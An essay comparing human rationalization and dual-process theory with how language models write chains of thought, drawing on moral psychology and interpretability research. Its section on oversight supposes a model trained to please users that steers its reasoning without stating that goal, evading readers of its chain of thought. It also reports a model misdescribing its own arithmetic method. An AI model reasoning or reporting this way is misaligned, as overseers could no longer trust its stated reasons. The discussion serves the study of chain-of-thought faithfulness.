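# Human rationalization and dual-process psychology as a model of how language models deliberate

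## What is being compared, and what would it mean for the comparison to hold?

To rationalize is to give reasons for a judgment or act that those reasons did not cause. Psychologists have studied rationalization in people for decades, often alongside dual-process theories, which divide thinking into an automatic kind and a kind that takes attention and effort. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now often write out reasoning before they answer. Some researchers have asked whether that reasoning is rationalization, as people's reasons for their judgments often are.

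A standard example of human rationalization comes from Haidt (2001), *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*. Julie and Mark, a brother and sister on holiday, decide to sleep together once. They use two forms of contraception, keep the night a secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people who hear the story condemn it immediately and only then look for reasons. They bring up inbreeding, then remember that the pair used contraception. They say the pair will be hurt, although the story rules that out. Many finish with something like "I don't know, I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong."

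In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) gave five small language models descriptions of social behavior and asked whether each behavior was acceptable. The prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", after which the model wrote some reasoning and then its answer. The researchers could predict the eventual answer from the model's internal state at the colon, before it had written anything. Their predictions scored above 0.99 for all five models, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

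Although the two cases look alike, Haidt's listeners state a verdict before arguing for it, while the models give their argument first. The comparison therefore depends on whether a model reaches its verdict internally before it writes the argument, which a reader cannot see in the text.

### How a language model produces its reasoning

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for each token that might come next, written p(x<sub>k+1</sub> | x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>k</sub>). One such run of the network, from input to output, is a forward pass. The software then picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. This repeated process is called autoregressive generation.

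Training sets a language model's weights, the stored parameters that then stay the same from one forward pass to the next. The activations are the intermediate values the network computes during a pass, and they change with the text. A disposition, meaning a learned tendency to respond in a certain way to a certain kind of situation, is stored in the model's weights, much as a person's dispositions reside in their habits. Every forward pass uses the weights, so a disposition can affect every token.

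A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, illustrate it with a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12 cm. Asked for the perimeter, a model writes that it needs the third side, applies Pythagoras's theorem, gets 13, and adds the three sides to reach 30. Each written token becomes input to later forward passes, so the model can use the 13 when it adds the sides. Early users got models to write chains of thought by asking for them. Developers of reasoning models train for them by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a grader scores the results, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely, including the chains of thought as well as the answers.

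Researchers commonly use two tools to study a model's activations as well as its text. The first is a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from the activations. Cox and colleagues built theirs by averaging the activations at the colon over questions that the model went on to answer "yes", then subtracting the same average for "no". This gives a direction, w = μ<sub>yes</sub> − μ<sub>no</sub>, and the more closely a new question's activations align with it, the more likely the model is to answer "yes". The second tool is activation steering, in which the researcher adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model writes and observes what changes. When Cox and colleagues steered one model toward calling a false sentence about sport plausible, it wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and answered accordingly. Steering can provide evidence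 that a direction affects what the model does, whereas a probe shows only that the information is present. On the one reasoning model that Cox and colleagues tried, probing had some success and steering had little.

Faithfulness is the degree to which a chain of thought reflects the computation that produced the answer. Barez and colleagues require that the conclusion depend on the written steps, that the steps leave out no critical cause, and that the reasoning be sound. Suppose someone adds a false line to the triangle problem, saying that the three sides add up to 32. A model might write the same derivation as before, end it with 32, and never mention that it copied the number from that line. That chain of thought would be unfaithful even though most of the geometry is correct. Soundness doesn't belong with the other requirements, because a model can reason badly and still record that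 reasoning accurately. Barez and colleagues partly concede this.

### The proposed mapping

Type 1 processing, popularly called System 1, runs autonomously, without using working memory, the limited store that holds what a person is currently thinking about. Type 2 processing, or System 2, depends on working memory and lets a person imagine a hypothetical situation and reason through its consequences. Evans and Stanovich (2013) give these definitions in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, a reply to critics who doubt that there are two kinds of thinking. They treat Type 1 as usually faster, but they don't define either type by its speed.

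The comparison with language models pairs the parts like this:

| In a person | In a language model | Why one might pair them |
|---|---|---|
| Intuition | Forward pass | Each yields a response without visible steps |
| Inner or spoken reasoning | Chain of thought | Each step remains available to the next |
| Motive | Trained disposition | Each can tilt which considerations come up |
| Social audience | Grader in training, or user | Each favors reasons that go over well |

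Some of these pairs fit better than others. A chain of thought is made of forward passes, so whatever corresponds to intuition in a model also does the deliberating. The audience pair fits poorly for a different reason. In Haidt's account, a person faces someone who wants a justification now, and responds like a lawyer building a case. A user can be that audience for a model, but a grader can't, because grading happens during training and the grader is usually gone by the time the model answers users. The grader's lasting effect is a disposition in the model, which belongs in the row above.

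### Three claims that can come apart

"The model is only rationalizing" can mean at least three things. The order claim is that the verdict was settled before the reasoning began. The steering claim is that dispositions shape which steps the reasoning takes, whether or not the verdict is already settled. The report claim is that the stated reasons misdescribe what caused the verdict. All three seem to be true in the story of Julie and Mark, which makes them easy to confuse, but any of them can be true while the others are false.

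The order claim is true of a model whose answer is fixed before it writes any reasoning. Suppose a user asks a model whether 91 is prime and tells it to try dividing by 2, 3, 5 and 7, in that order. Suppose also that 7 × 13 = 91 was so common in the training text that the answer "no" is fixed before the model writes anything. The model writes that it recalled the answer and is now checking it, and then does the divisions. The verdict came before the divisions, but the user chose those steps, and the model gave a true account of where its answer came from.

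To illustrate the steering claim, suppose that training has left a model with a strong habit of caution, and someone asks it whether to lend money to a cousin. The answer isn't settled when the model starts writing, but the habit leads it to bring up risks more readily than benefits. It then advises against the loan, citing those risks and adding that it tends to give risk a lot of weight. The risks did determine the advice, which would have been different if the model had written down other considerations. The disposition therefore had a large influence, even though the model reached its verdict last and reported its reasons accurately.

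Jack Lindsey and colleagues found a real example of the report claim when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. As Barez and colleagues recount it, the model combined something like a lookup table ("add something near 36 to something near 60") with other features that calculate the sum. When asked how it had got the answer, it said it had used the schoolbook method of adding digit by digit and carrying, which was wrong. The example does not support the order claim, because the model reached 95 through its working and there is no reason to think it leaned toward 95 beforehand. The explanation did come after the answer, but the model gave it in reply to a later question, and nobody had offered it as the route to the sum.

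The steering claim is worth testing only if it means that a disposition favoring certain conclusions or goals makes the reasoning take steps it would not otherwise have taken. On a looser reading, the claim is trivially true, because a model's weights shape every token of every chain of thought, including flawless arithmetic.

Each claim therefore needs its own evidence. Predicting an answer early is not enough to support the order claim, because the answer may still change. Cox and colleagues also gave their models a task about spotting anachronisms, where probes predicted the answers almost perfectly. When they replaced the model's reasoning with a misleading chain of thought, the answer still changed more than half the time in every model. The steering claim would be supported if altering a disposition changed the steps. To test the report claim, a researcher has to know a cause independently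 and then check whether the stated reasons mention it. For each claim, the comparison with people holds to the extent that models and people show similar results in such tests.

### Who draws the comparison, and how cautiously

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, reverse the comparison by modeling people as language models. In their account, a person decides by completing a pattern, one symbol at a time. If Alice is hungry, likes apples and sees an apple and a banana, the likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also recalls that Bob asked her to save the apple for him, she likely eats the banana. Information that a person recalls often enough passes into the parameters of the predicting network and then affects behavior without being recalled. This is a fair description of how a habit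 forms.

They also describe the dispute over human reasons in terms of x, what goes through a person's mind before an act y, and z, what the person says afterwards. Rationalists hold that x contains reasons that justify y. Intuitionists such as Haidt place the justification in z, and hold that x caused y but need not contain anything that others would accept as a good reason. A chain of thought corresponds to x because it comes before the answer. It is also part of the input that produces the answer, so it could cause the answer, unlike reasons offered after a verdict. This is probably the most important difference between the two opening examples.

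Leibo and colleagues posit only that people can be modeled as if they worked this way, not that they really do, and they judge a theory by its usefulness. That is reasonable, but it limits what their work can support here. A model of people built out of language models will resemble language models, so the resemblance is not independent evidence that people and language models deliberate alike.

Barez and colleagues discuss human parallels in an appendix. They mention people who give plausible but wrong explanations of their own choices, and split-brain patients, whose hemispheres have been surgically disconnected. In these patients, the speaking hemisphere explains actions that the other one started. They also mention fast and slow thinking, but note that current models have no clear architectural division between the two. They call the human phenomena "conceptually similar" and describe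 the split-brain parallel as speculative. They say they are not claiming that models have human-like cognition, and they warn readers against anthropomorphism.

Barez and colleagues also reject the idea that models may rationalize because people do. They argue that in critical fields others can check a person's account against documents and licenses, and that training can push a model, by design or by accident, to keep an objective out of its written reasoning. They also argue that researchers may inspect a model's activations but have no right to inspect a person's thoughts. They add that people are not normally trained to separate what they think from what they say, but this is open to doubt, because learning to be polite can involve such training. The argument about inspecting activations is stronger, though it depends on tools that Barez and colleagues describe as resource-intensive and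 hard to scale.

Other work from 2026 borrows the vocabulary more lightly. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents rationalism, intuitionism and dual-process theory as background for discussing how AI agents behave morally. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) places Haidt's quick intuitions and slower rationalization beside a model trained to imitate human moral writing, but explicitly disclaims any structural analogy. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) uses Haidt's theory to help motivate an experiment on seven models. Adding a positive emotion to a situation raised the models' ratings of how acceptable it was, and adding a negative one lowered them. These shifts reversed up to 20% of yes-or-no judgments and were smaller in more capable models. An intuitionist would expect such shifts in people, but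 in a model they could equally come from having learned how proud or frightened people write about right and wrong. The shifts also don't show what part the models' reasoning played.

### What a reader of the reasoning could miss

The comparison matters in practice for oversight, because developers and researchers read chains of thought to find out what a model is doing and why, and many build on what they find. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers about chain of thought from 2024 and 2025. In 21.7% of them, a method or a safety argument depended on the written reasoning being a true account of the model's computation. For papers on medical AI, the figure was 14 out of 35. These numbers are rough. When a person checked 100 papers by hand, GPT-4o's rating was within one level of theirs on a five-level scale 80% of the time, and some of GPT-4o's errors inflated the count.

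Now suppose that a model's goals consist of dispositions that act at every step, and that training has rewarded answers that please the user. When the model assesses a user's business plan, it is slightly more likely at each step to write an encouraging point than a discouraging one. Every sentence it writes may be true and relevant. No sentence mentions pleasing the user, because the goal affected which premises the model wrote without being one of them. Someone who checks the argument line by line could easily miss the goal.

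Barez and colleagues report a good reply to this worry among the views opposed to their own. On hard tasks a model needs its intermediate steps, so harmful conduct that takes real planning will tend to leave the plan in the text, where a monitor can find it. This reply works best for schemes with several parts to keep track of. It works less well for a leaning toward the agreeable answer, which requires no such tracking and only has to make one next sentence slightly more likely than another.

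## What do psychologists mean by fast and slow thinking, and does the division hold?

Comparing a forward pass to intuition and a chain of thought to deliberation only makes sense if human thinking divides in two. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about whether it does. They agree that people sometimes answer on impulse and sometimes work an answer out, but they disagree about whether these involve two different kinds of process, and about which one produces the answer when a person has time for both.

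### What defines each type

Evans and Stanovich define the two types by whether processing is autonomous and whether it depends on working memory. Type 1 processing is autonomous, which means it runs whenever its trigger appears. Type 2 processing can deal with hypothetical situations because of what Stanovich calls cognitive decoupling, which means keeping a supposition separate from one's beliefs. For example, someone deciding whether to take a job in another city has to imagine living there without losing track of where they live now.

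On this account, speed, consciousness and proneness to error often go with one type or the other, but they define neither. Type 1 covers some emotional reactions and inborn responses, as well as associations that a person has practiced until they became automatic. This variety is one reason Evans and Stanovich gave up the labels System 1 and System 2, which suggest a single system on each side.

Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) made the labels "fast" and "slow" famous. In the popular picture, System 1 makes quick mistakes that the slower System 2 sometimes corrects. Evans and Stanovich reject the ideas that Type 1 processing is always responsible for bias and that Type 2 processing is always correct. Intuition does well where familiar cues are reliable, and badly where someone has arranged the cues to exploit it, as supermarkets do with their floor space. De Neys (2020),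 in *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy*, makes the same criticism of research on moral judgment, where people have often assumed that deliberate answers are correct by definition.

Dual-process theorists also disagree about how the two types of processing interact. Evans, Stanovich and Kahneman hold a default-interventionist view, in which Type 1 processing supplies an answer and Type 2 processing may intervene to change it. In Steven Sloman's parallel-competitive theory, both types work on the problem from the start, and any conflict between them has to be resolved. The order claim fits more naturally with default interventionism, because on that view a person already has an answer when deliberation begins. Even so, the answer isn't settled until the person keeps or replaces it.

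### The bat and the ball

The best-known illustration of fast and slow thinking is a short arithmetic problem. A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Most people say 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The ball costs 5 cents and the bat costs $1.05.

*Conflict Detection and Logical Complexity* attributes the mistake to how naturally $1.10 splits into $1 and 10 cents, which makes the answer irresistible to many people. The errors are not random. In the data that *Slower is not always better* reports, 259 responses were the intuitive wrong answer and only 15 were wrong in some other way. Correct answers also took longer than the intuitive wrong one.

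The response times don't establish the default interventionist account, in which everybody first thinks of 10 cents and a few people then check it. Bago and De Neys (2017), in *Fast logic?*, make the general point that people who answer correctly but slowly may have started reasoning at once, without ever considering the wrong answer. Shane Frederick, who included the problem in his Cognitive Reflection Test, reported that people who got his problems right had often thought of the wrong answer first, judging by what they said and scribbled in the margin, but he gave no count. *Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring the Source and Nature of Noise* calls the usual dual-process reading of the problem an oversimplification, and looks at how people's answers are distributed as well as how quickly they come.

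### Asking for two answers

Valerie Thompson and colleagues developed a two-response method to find out what people think first. Participants give the first answer that comes to mind, then see the problem again and take as long as they like. However, some participants might deliberate before giving their first answer. Bago and De Neys then ran four experiments designed to prevent this, with 99 to 115 people in each.

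They used base-rate problems and syllogisms. In a base-rate problem, a participant might read that a study included 995 engineers and 5 boxers, and that one person picked from it at random is strong. The participant then judged whether that person was more likely to be an engineer or a boxer. The stereotype favors the boxer, but engineers outnumber boxers by 199 to 1, so the boxer is the better guess only if strength is more than 199 times as common among boxers as among engineers. In the syllogisms, participants judged whether a conclusion followed from two premises. Half the problems of each kind were what the researchers called conflict problems, in which the stereotype or the believability of the conclusion pointed to the wrong answer.

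The first experiment only told people to answer quickly. The second gave them three seconds, about as long as a separate group had needed just to read the problem and click on something. In the third, participants had to remember a pattern of four dots in a three-by-three grid while giving their first answer. This burdens working memory, so it should interfere with Type 2 processing. The fourth combined the deadline with the memory task, which continued through the final answer.

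Averaged over the four experiments, the conflict problems came out as follows:

| First answer, then final answer | Base-rate problems | Syllogisms |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then wrong | 56.7% | 48.1% |
| Right, then right | 30.0% | 42.3% |
| Wrong, then right | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| Right, then wrong | 3.2% | 3.6% |

When people ended with the right answer, they had usually started with it (74.8% of the time on base-rate problems and 87.6% on syllogisms). Neither the deadline nor the dots made being right both times less common, and on syllogisms it was more common under load. The standard account, in which the typical correct reasoner has to overcome a wrong intuition, therefore describes only a minority of the correct answers.

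With two options to choose from, some people will be right by luck. Bago and De Neys reply that guessers would do equally badly on problems where intuition and logic agree (no-conflict problems), and their participants did much better on those. A rough estimate of the effect of luck assumes that everyone who wasn't guessing followed the stereotype or the believable conclusion. Wrong first answers on the no-conflict problems would then come only from unlucky guesses, and lucky guesses on the conflict problems should be about as frequent. On that assumption, luck would produce correct first answers on about 8% of the base-rate conflict problems and 23% of the conflict syllogisms. The actual figures were 33% and 46%, so luck could explain a good part of the syllogism result but not much of the base-rate result.

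The same table supports the older theory in one respect. Wrong first answers were the most common kind, and with unlimited time people corrected only about 15% of them on the base-rate problems and 11% on the syllogisms. Overall, the final answer matched the first in 87% of cases on the base-rate problems and 90% on the syllogisms. These results don't establish the order claim, because the experiments didn't ask for reasons and the people who kept their answers may have done little further thinking. Those who changed their answers took longer in the second stage and had been less confident from the start.

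Asking people for a first answer probably didn't make them much more likely to stick with it, since their final scores were similar to those in earlier studies in which people answered only once.

It is less clear what produces a quick correct answer. *Intuitive Logic Revisited*, an earlier critique, argued that the idea of an intuitive logic needs extraordinarily strong evidence, and that its proponents should rule out other explanations, for instance by randomizing the content of the problems. Bago and De Neys partly did this by giving half the participants a conflict version of each problem and the other half a no-conflict version. But a person could still learn to go with the much larger group without calculating any probabilities. Under Evans and Stanovich's definition, applying a rule practiced until it needs no calculation is Type 1 processing. In line with this, Thompson (2018) describes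 experiments in which people gave answers consistent with logic and probability under a very tight deadline.

### The same test with moral dilemmas

In the footbridge dilemma, a person can save five people from a runaway trolley by pushing someone into its path. According to Joshua Greene's dual-process theory of moral judgment, people have an intuitive emotional reaction against pushing and must deliberate to reach the utilitarian answer, which is to push because that saves more lives.

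Bago and De Neys applied the two-response method to dilemmas of this kind in *The intuitive greater good* (2019). Their four studies led them to reject the assumption that people must correct a contrary intuition to reach a utilitarian answer. Moral dilemmas, unlike logic problems, have no agreed correct answer, so this result concerns which answer comes to mind first, not whether that answer is right.

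In *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), Greene agrees that De Neys has made a compelling case against the idea that fast and slow processes compete in these dilemmas. He still thinks there are two distinct processes, one emotional and one rational, and regards studies of people with brain lesions as the best evidence for them. If he is right, a process can be rational in his sense and still produce its answer immediately.

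Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, reports a study in which thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to moral norms but no more sensitive to consequences. The original theory would predict more attention to consequences. According to the lecture notes *Conflicting Evidence against a Dual-Process Theory of Moral Judgement*, *The intuitive greater good* and a 2017 study by Bertram Gawronski and colleagues both count against the theory but seem to conflict with each other.

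### Are there really two types?

Many critics have objected to the long lists of paired features. Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul argued that features such as being fast, unconscious and automatic don't reliably occur together. Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer pointed out that six two-way distinctions give 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 possible combinations, so if thinking came in only two kinds, 62 of them should never occur. Magda Osman argued that single-system accounts can explain the same evidence.

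Evans and Stanovich concede that the features don't always occur together, but reply that a theory needs only one defining difference. Few theories in psychology could meet a requirement that half a dozen features correlate perfectly. David Melnikoff and John Bargh later repeated the objection, writing that nobody had shown that the features align. Defenders of the theory answered that Evans and Stanovich had explicitly argued in 2013 against assuming that they do.

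That reply is fair, but it removes much of the appeal of dual-process theory, which was that a researcher who saw a fast answer could infer that it was intuitive, automatic and probably biased. Under the narrower definition, none of this follows from speed, and the researcher has to test whether working memory was involved.

The best evidence for two types of thinking comes from experiments that test whether people judge an argument by its logic or by whether they believe its conclusion. Consider the argument "No addictive things are inexpensive; some cigarettes are inexpensive; therefore, some addictive things are not cigarettes." The conclusion is true but doesn't follow. Across three experiments, people accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions like this one, but only 10% of invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. People rely more on belief and less on logic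 when they are rushed or have to remember something else at the same time. If these demands only made the task harder, we would expect more random answers, with both belief and logic losing influence.

This seems to conflict with Bago and De Neys's finding that a memory load did not reduce correct first answers, but the difficulty of the problems may explain the difference. Working out that puppies have four legs, given that all dogs do and that puppies are dogs, is much easier than judging the argument about cigarettes. It seems plausible that easy logical steps become automatic while harder ones still need working memory. The boundary between the types would then depend on the person's experience as well as the task.

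Evans and Stanovich also cite how people explain their answers as evidence for two types of processing. In the Wason selection task, four cards show A, D, 3 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule "if there is an A on one side, there is a 3 on the other." The correct choice is A and 7, since a 7 with an A behind it would break the rule, but only about 10% choose them. Many choose A and 3, apparently because the rule mentions them. When asked why, they justify their choice by the logic of the task, and Evans and Stanovich know of no case in which anyone cited the matching symbols. People who answer correctly can usually explain how they did it. This is direct evidence that people can be wrong about why they gave an answer. It is weaker evidence for two types of processing, since a single process could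 also have causes that people don't notice.

A single-process theorist can still say that one system switches to less demanding rules when time or memory runs short. The commentary *Only One?* (2013) argues that the model Evans and Stanovich end up with looks much like the single-process account they oppose. The experiments do show that only some answers depend on a limited resource. Whether to call that two types or one process with varying demands may be partly a matter of taste. The dependence on a limited resource is the useful part for a comparison with language models, because researchers can look for something like it in them.

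*Why It Matters* (2013), another commentary, argues that if Type 1 processes run to completion whenever something triggers them, they affect how a person represents the problem, and so the course and outcome of any Type 2 processing that follows. Intuition can then influence deliberation even when it hasn't given the person a conclusion to defend.

### What makes a person start deliberating?

De Neys proposed a broader revision in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 2023, and the journal published it with 34 commentaries. He rejects exclusivity, the assumption that certain answers can come only from intuition and others only from deliberation. If intuition offers only "10 cents" in the bat-and-ball problem, it is hard to explain why anyone who has thought of that answer would suspect that it needs checking.

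De Neys's solution is that several answers can arise intuitively, with different strengths. When one is much stronger than the rest, the person gives it without deliberating. When two are about equally strong, the person feels uncertain and, if the uncertainty is high enough, deliberates until it falls. The confidence ratings in *Fast logic?* fit this well. According to The Psychologist's summary of that work, people who were less sure of their first answer spent longer on the problem afterward and were more likely to change their minds. In *Fast and slow thinking*, Bago, Frey and colleagues also looked for conflict in recordings of the brain's electrical activity during base-rate problems, and report that sensitivity to conflict appears early.

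Some commentators doubted that people have genuine logical intuitions. Others thought the two-system approach was a useful heuristic but didn't describe behavior accurately. In De Neys's model, intuition and deliberation still differ, but neither is assumed to produce the better answer. A person who deliberates may also be choosing between answers that intuition has already supplied.

### Habits that choose the goal

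Research on reinforcement learning, which studies how people, animals and machines learn from reward, has a more precise version of the division. *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning* links System 1 to "model-free" learning and System 2 to "model-based" learning, where the "model" is a person's knowledge of what leads to what.

A model-free learner stores a value for each action and adjusts it after each result. A common rule is Q(a) ← Q(a) + α[r − Q(a)], where Q(a) is the stored value of action a, r is the reward just received, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. A model-based learner instead predicts the results of each action and calculates the action's value from them as Q(a) = Σ<sub>s</sub> P(s | a)V(s), where P(s | a) is the chance that the action leads to situation s and V(s) is how good that situation would be.

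Suppose a commuter's usual route has a stored value of 8, and one morning it is closed, giving a reward of 0. With a learning rate of α = 0.1, the stored value drops only to 7.2, so a commuter acting on habit would still favor the closed road the next day. A commuter who plans can change routes as soon as they hear about the closure. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* describes planning as flexible but in need of far more computation than habits, which are inflexible.

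People seem to take that effort into account. *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kool, 2018) describes a game in which people who planned more also earned more (a correlation of 0.55 among 184 people), and an older version in which planning made no reliable difference to earnings. When researchers multiplied the rewards by five, people planned more in the first game but not in the older one.

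Planning also needs a goal, and outside the laboratory there are far too many possible goals to evaluate one by one. Kool's review suggests that habit can narrow them. For example, a journalist who has learned that interviews are usually worthwhile sets out to get them each day without reconsidering the goal. Getting them still takes planning, because reaching a president requires different steps from reaching a dissident.

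Fiery Cushman and Adam Morris tested this idea in *Habitual control of goal selection in humans* (2015). In the version that Kool describes, participants chose each turn between two actions from a set of four. Actions 1 and 3 usually led to a blue state, and the other two to a red one. Occasionally the game went to a green state instead, with the same probability whatever the participant chose. Participants could win a reward after reaching any of these states.

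The important turns ended in green. Suppose someone chooses action 1, aiming for blue, but lands on green and wins a reward. Later the game offers action 3, another way to reach blue. A pure planner has no new reason to choose it, because every action is equally likely to lead to green. A simple habit wouldn't favor it either, because the reward followed action 1. Yet across several experiments, such rewards influenced whether people chose the other action with the same goal. Cushman and Morris conclude that the reward had strengthened the goal of reaching blue. Once participants had that goal, they could identify action 3 by planning how to reach it.

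This is the human result that comes closest to a learned disposition steering explicit reasoning. The habit influences which goal people pursue, not which action they take to reach it, and their planning may be competent. Someone who examined only the plan would see a sensible way of reaching blue, with no sign that an irrelevant reward had made blue attractive. But the participants didn't have to justify their choices, so we can't tell from the experiment whether they knew why they wanted blue.

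Habits may also influence which options a person considers. Morris, Phillips and Cushman (2016) argue in *Habits of thought generate candidate actions for choice* that actions that have generally been valuable come to mind more readily, and that people then choose among them by their value in the case at hand. These actions kept coming to mind even when the task made them inappropriate. Similarly, in the example about lending money to a cousin, the cautious model's disposition determined which considerations came up. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, found another combination of habit and planning, in which people planned a step or so ahead and relied on stored values for what lay beyond. Under time pressure, they stopped planning and relied on stored values alone.

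In his dissertation, *Habits of thought*, Morris (2022) found that people kept setting goals and considering options that had once brought rewards, even when they knew the rewards were irrelevant. He found no such habit for sequences of button presses that people had learned as a unit. Habits in general are also hard to create in the laboratory. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failures to induce them experimentally.

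A later test of goal habits had mixed results. In *Reward Reinforcement Creates Enduring Facilitation of Goal-directed Behavior*, Ballard, Waskom and colleagues (2024) had 86 people judge moving patterns by color, shape or direction. A symbol on each trial told them which rule to use. Correct answers earned a reward 85% of the time under one rule and 15% of the time under the others. After participants knew the rewards had stopped, they were still slightly faster and more accurate with the rule that had been rewarded more often. But the researchers found no reliable evidence of greater difficulty switching to another rule, which would be expected of a true habit. Since the symbol told participants which rule to follow, the experiment measured how well they pursued a goal they had been given. Cushman and Morris had let people choose the goal, and the steering claim needs evidence from that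 kind of choice.

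## Do people judge first and reason afterwards?

Unlike the participants in the experiments on habitual goals, people who make moral judgments often have to defend them, and psychologists have argued at length about whether the verdict or the reasoning comes first. When Haidt set out his theory in 2001, the leading approach came from Lawrence Kohlberg, who gave people dilemmas and studied how they justified their answers. In his best-known dilemma, a man called Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that may save his dying wife. Kohlberg believed that people make such decisions by conscious reasoning, even if feelings influence that reasoning. Haidt objected that a match between people's reasons and their verdicts doesn't show which came first. For example, opponents of abortion tend to believe that life begins at conception, but they may have opposed abortion first and adopted the belief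 to support that position.

### The social intuitionist model

Haidt defines a moral intuition as a judgment of good or bad that appears suddenly in consciousness, without any awareness of having weighed evidence or drawn an inference. Moral reasoning is conscious and proceeds in steps. His social intuitionist model connects intuition, judgment and reasoning through six links. Suppose Beth tells her friend Ana that a colleague, Robert, has treated her badly.

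Ana immediately feels that Robert did wrong (intuitive judgment). When someone asks her why, she looks for arguments that support what she already thinks (post hoc reasoning). She gives these arguments to another friend, Carl, and may persuade him (reasoned persuasion). Haidt suspects that arguments persuade by triggering new feelings in the listener rather than by their logic. Carl may also come to disapprove of Robert because his friends do, without hearing any argument (social persuasion).

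Haidt considers the other two links rare. In reasoned judgment, Ana reasons her way to a verdict that goes against her intuition. Haidt expects this mainly when her intuition is weak and she has mental capacity to spare, and he thinks she may still feel a strong intuition that contradicts the verdict she states. In private reflection, she imagines the episode from Robert's side and feels a second intuition that conflicts with the first. She then goes with the stronger of the two or uses a principle to choose between them.

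In this model, a person's reasoning therefore does cause moral judgments, but usually other people's. Ana's arguments can change Carl's mind, and his reply can change hers. Haidt doubts that people often change their own verdicts by thinking alone. In *Moral Psychology*, an overview of his research, he later called this view "intuitive primacy (but not dictatorship)." He is describing how people judge, not recommending it, and he cites evidence that following moral intuitions can have disastrous results in public policy.

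### Four reasons to doubt that reasoning causes judgment

Haidt's first reason is that people evaluate things quickly and automatically. After watching a stranger for as little as five seconds, they form almost the same impression as they do after watching for much longer. The second is that people's desire to agree with their friends and protect their self-image biases their reasoning. The third is that people readily invent explanations for actions whose causes they can't observe. The fourth is that moral behavior correlates more with emotion than with reasoning ability. Psychopaths, for example, know the rules and understand the harm they do, but don't care.

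Much of this evidence comes from outside moral judgment, so Haidt presented the model as a plausible alternative, not an established fact. The review *Moral judgment as information processing* points out that most demonstrations of motivated reasoning involve people judging themselves, whereas moral judgments usually concern others. But it does find evidence that moral verdicts bias later reasoning, for instance about whether a legal procedure was fair.

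The fourth reason may even count against the model. Haidt describes patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the bridge of the nose. They feel nothing when they see pictures of mutilation and make terrible life decisions, yet they handle hypothetical moral dilemmas normally. If this is right, people can reach ordinary moral verdicts without the gut reaction, at least after years of learning what those verdicts are.

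Haidt also says that private reasoning may work objectively when a person has enough time, wants to be accurate, and has no verdict to defend and nobody to please. Haidt thinks that unemotional dilemmas in a laboratory may meet these conditions, while gossip and real arguments don't. That is plausible, but it makes the model hard to test, because a defender can say that any laboratory result in favor of reasoning is due to the artificial setting.

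### Moral dumbfounding

The story of Julie and Mark comes from *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000), a Lund University report on a study of about thirty students at the University of Virginia. According to *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, the students faced five tasks. The researchers expected them to weigh pros and cons calmly in Heinz's dilemma, but to react strongly without having reasons in the other four: the story of Julie and Mark, a story about cannibalism, a request to drink juice that had touched a sterilized cockroach, and a request to sign away their souls after death. An interviewer then challenged the students' reasons. When they condemned Julie and Mark, he replied that nobody had come to harm and that a disgusting act isn't wrong just because it is disgusting.

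Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) report in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* that 20% of the students initially said the pair's behavior was OK, and 32% said so by the end. Roughly 15% of those who had first condemned it therefore changed their minds during the interview. The rest showed at least the stubborn part of what the original researchers called moral dumbfounding, "the stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a moral judgment without supporting reasons," but they may still have had reasons for condemning the pair.

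The finding had a large influence. In *Our multi system moral psychology*, Cushman, Young and Greene (2010) call people's inability to explain strong moral convictions a central motivation for intuition-based theories. But McHugh (2018) points out in *It's wrong but I can't explain why!* that for a long time the direct evidence for dumbfounding consisted of this one small study, which never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

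Even a clear case of dumbfounding would only indirectly support the claim that people judge first and reason afterwards. The interviews didn't establish when the students reached their verdicts, and people can hold on to a verdict after losing the reasons that led them to it. Royzman and colleagues cite an experiment in which people read cases suggesting that risk-takers make either better or worse firefighters. The researchers then told them that the evidence was worthless, but this had little effect on their beliefs. These people had reasoned from evidence to a conclusion, yet they might well have looked dumbfounded if someone had later asked them to defend it.

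Dumbfounding also differs from rationalization, because a person who admits to having no reason may be reporting accurately. Any rationalizing would have happened earlier in the interview.

### Did people really have no reasons?

Royzman and colleagues suspected that participants didn't believe the story. They asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of it were, from 0 to 100. The students accepted that Julie and Mark would keep their secret (83 on average), but not that sleeping together would leave their relationship unharmed (25) or have no bad consequences for them or those close to them (20).

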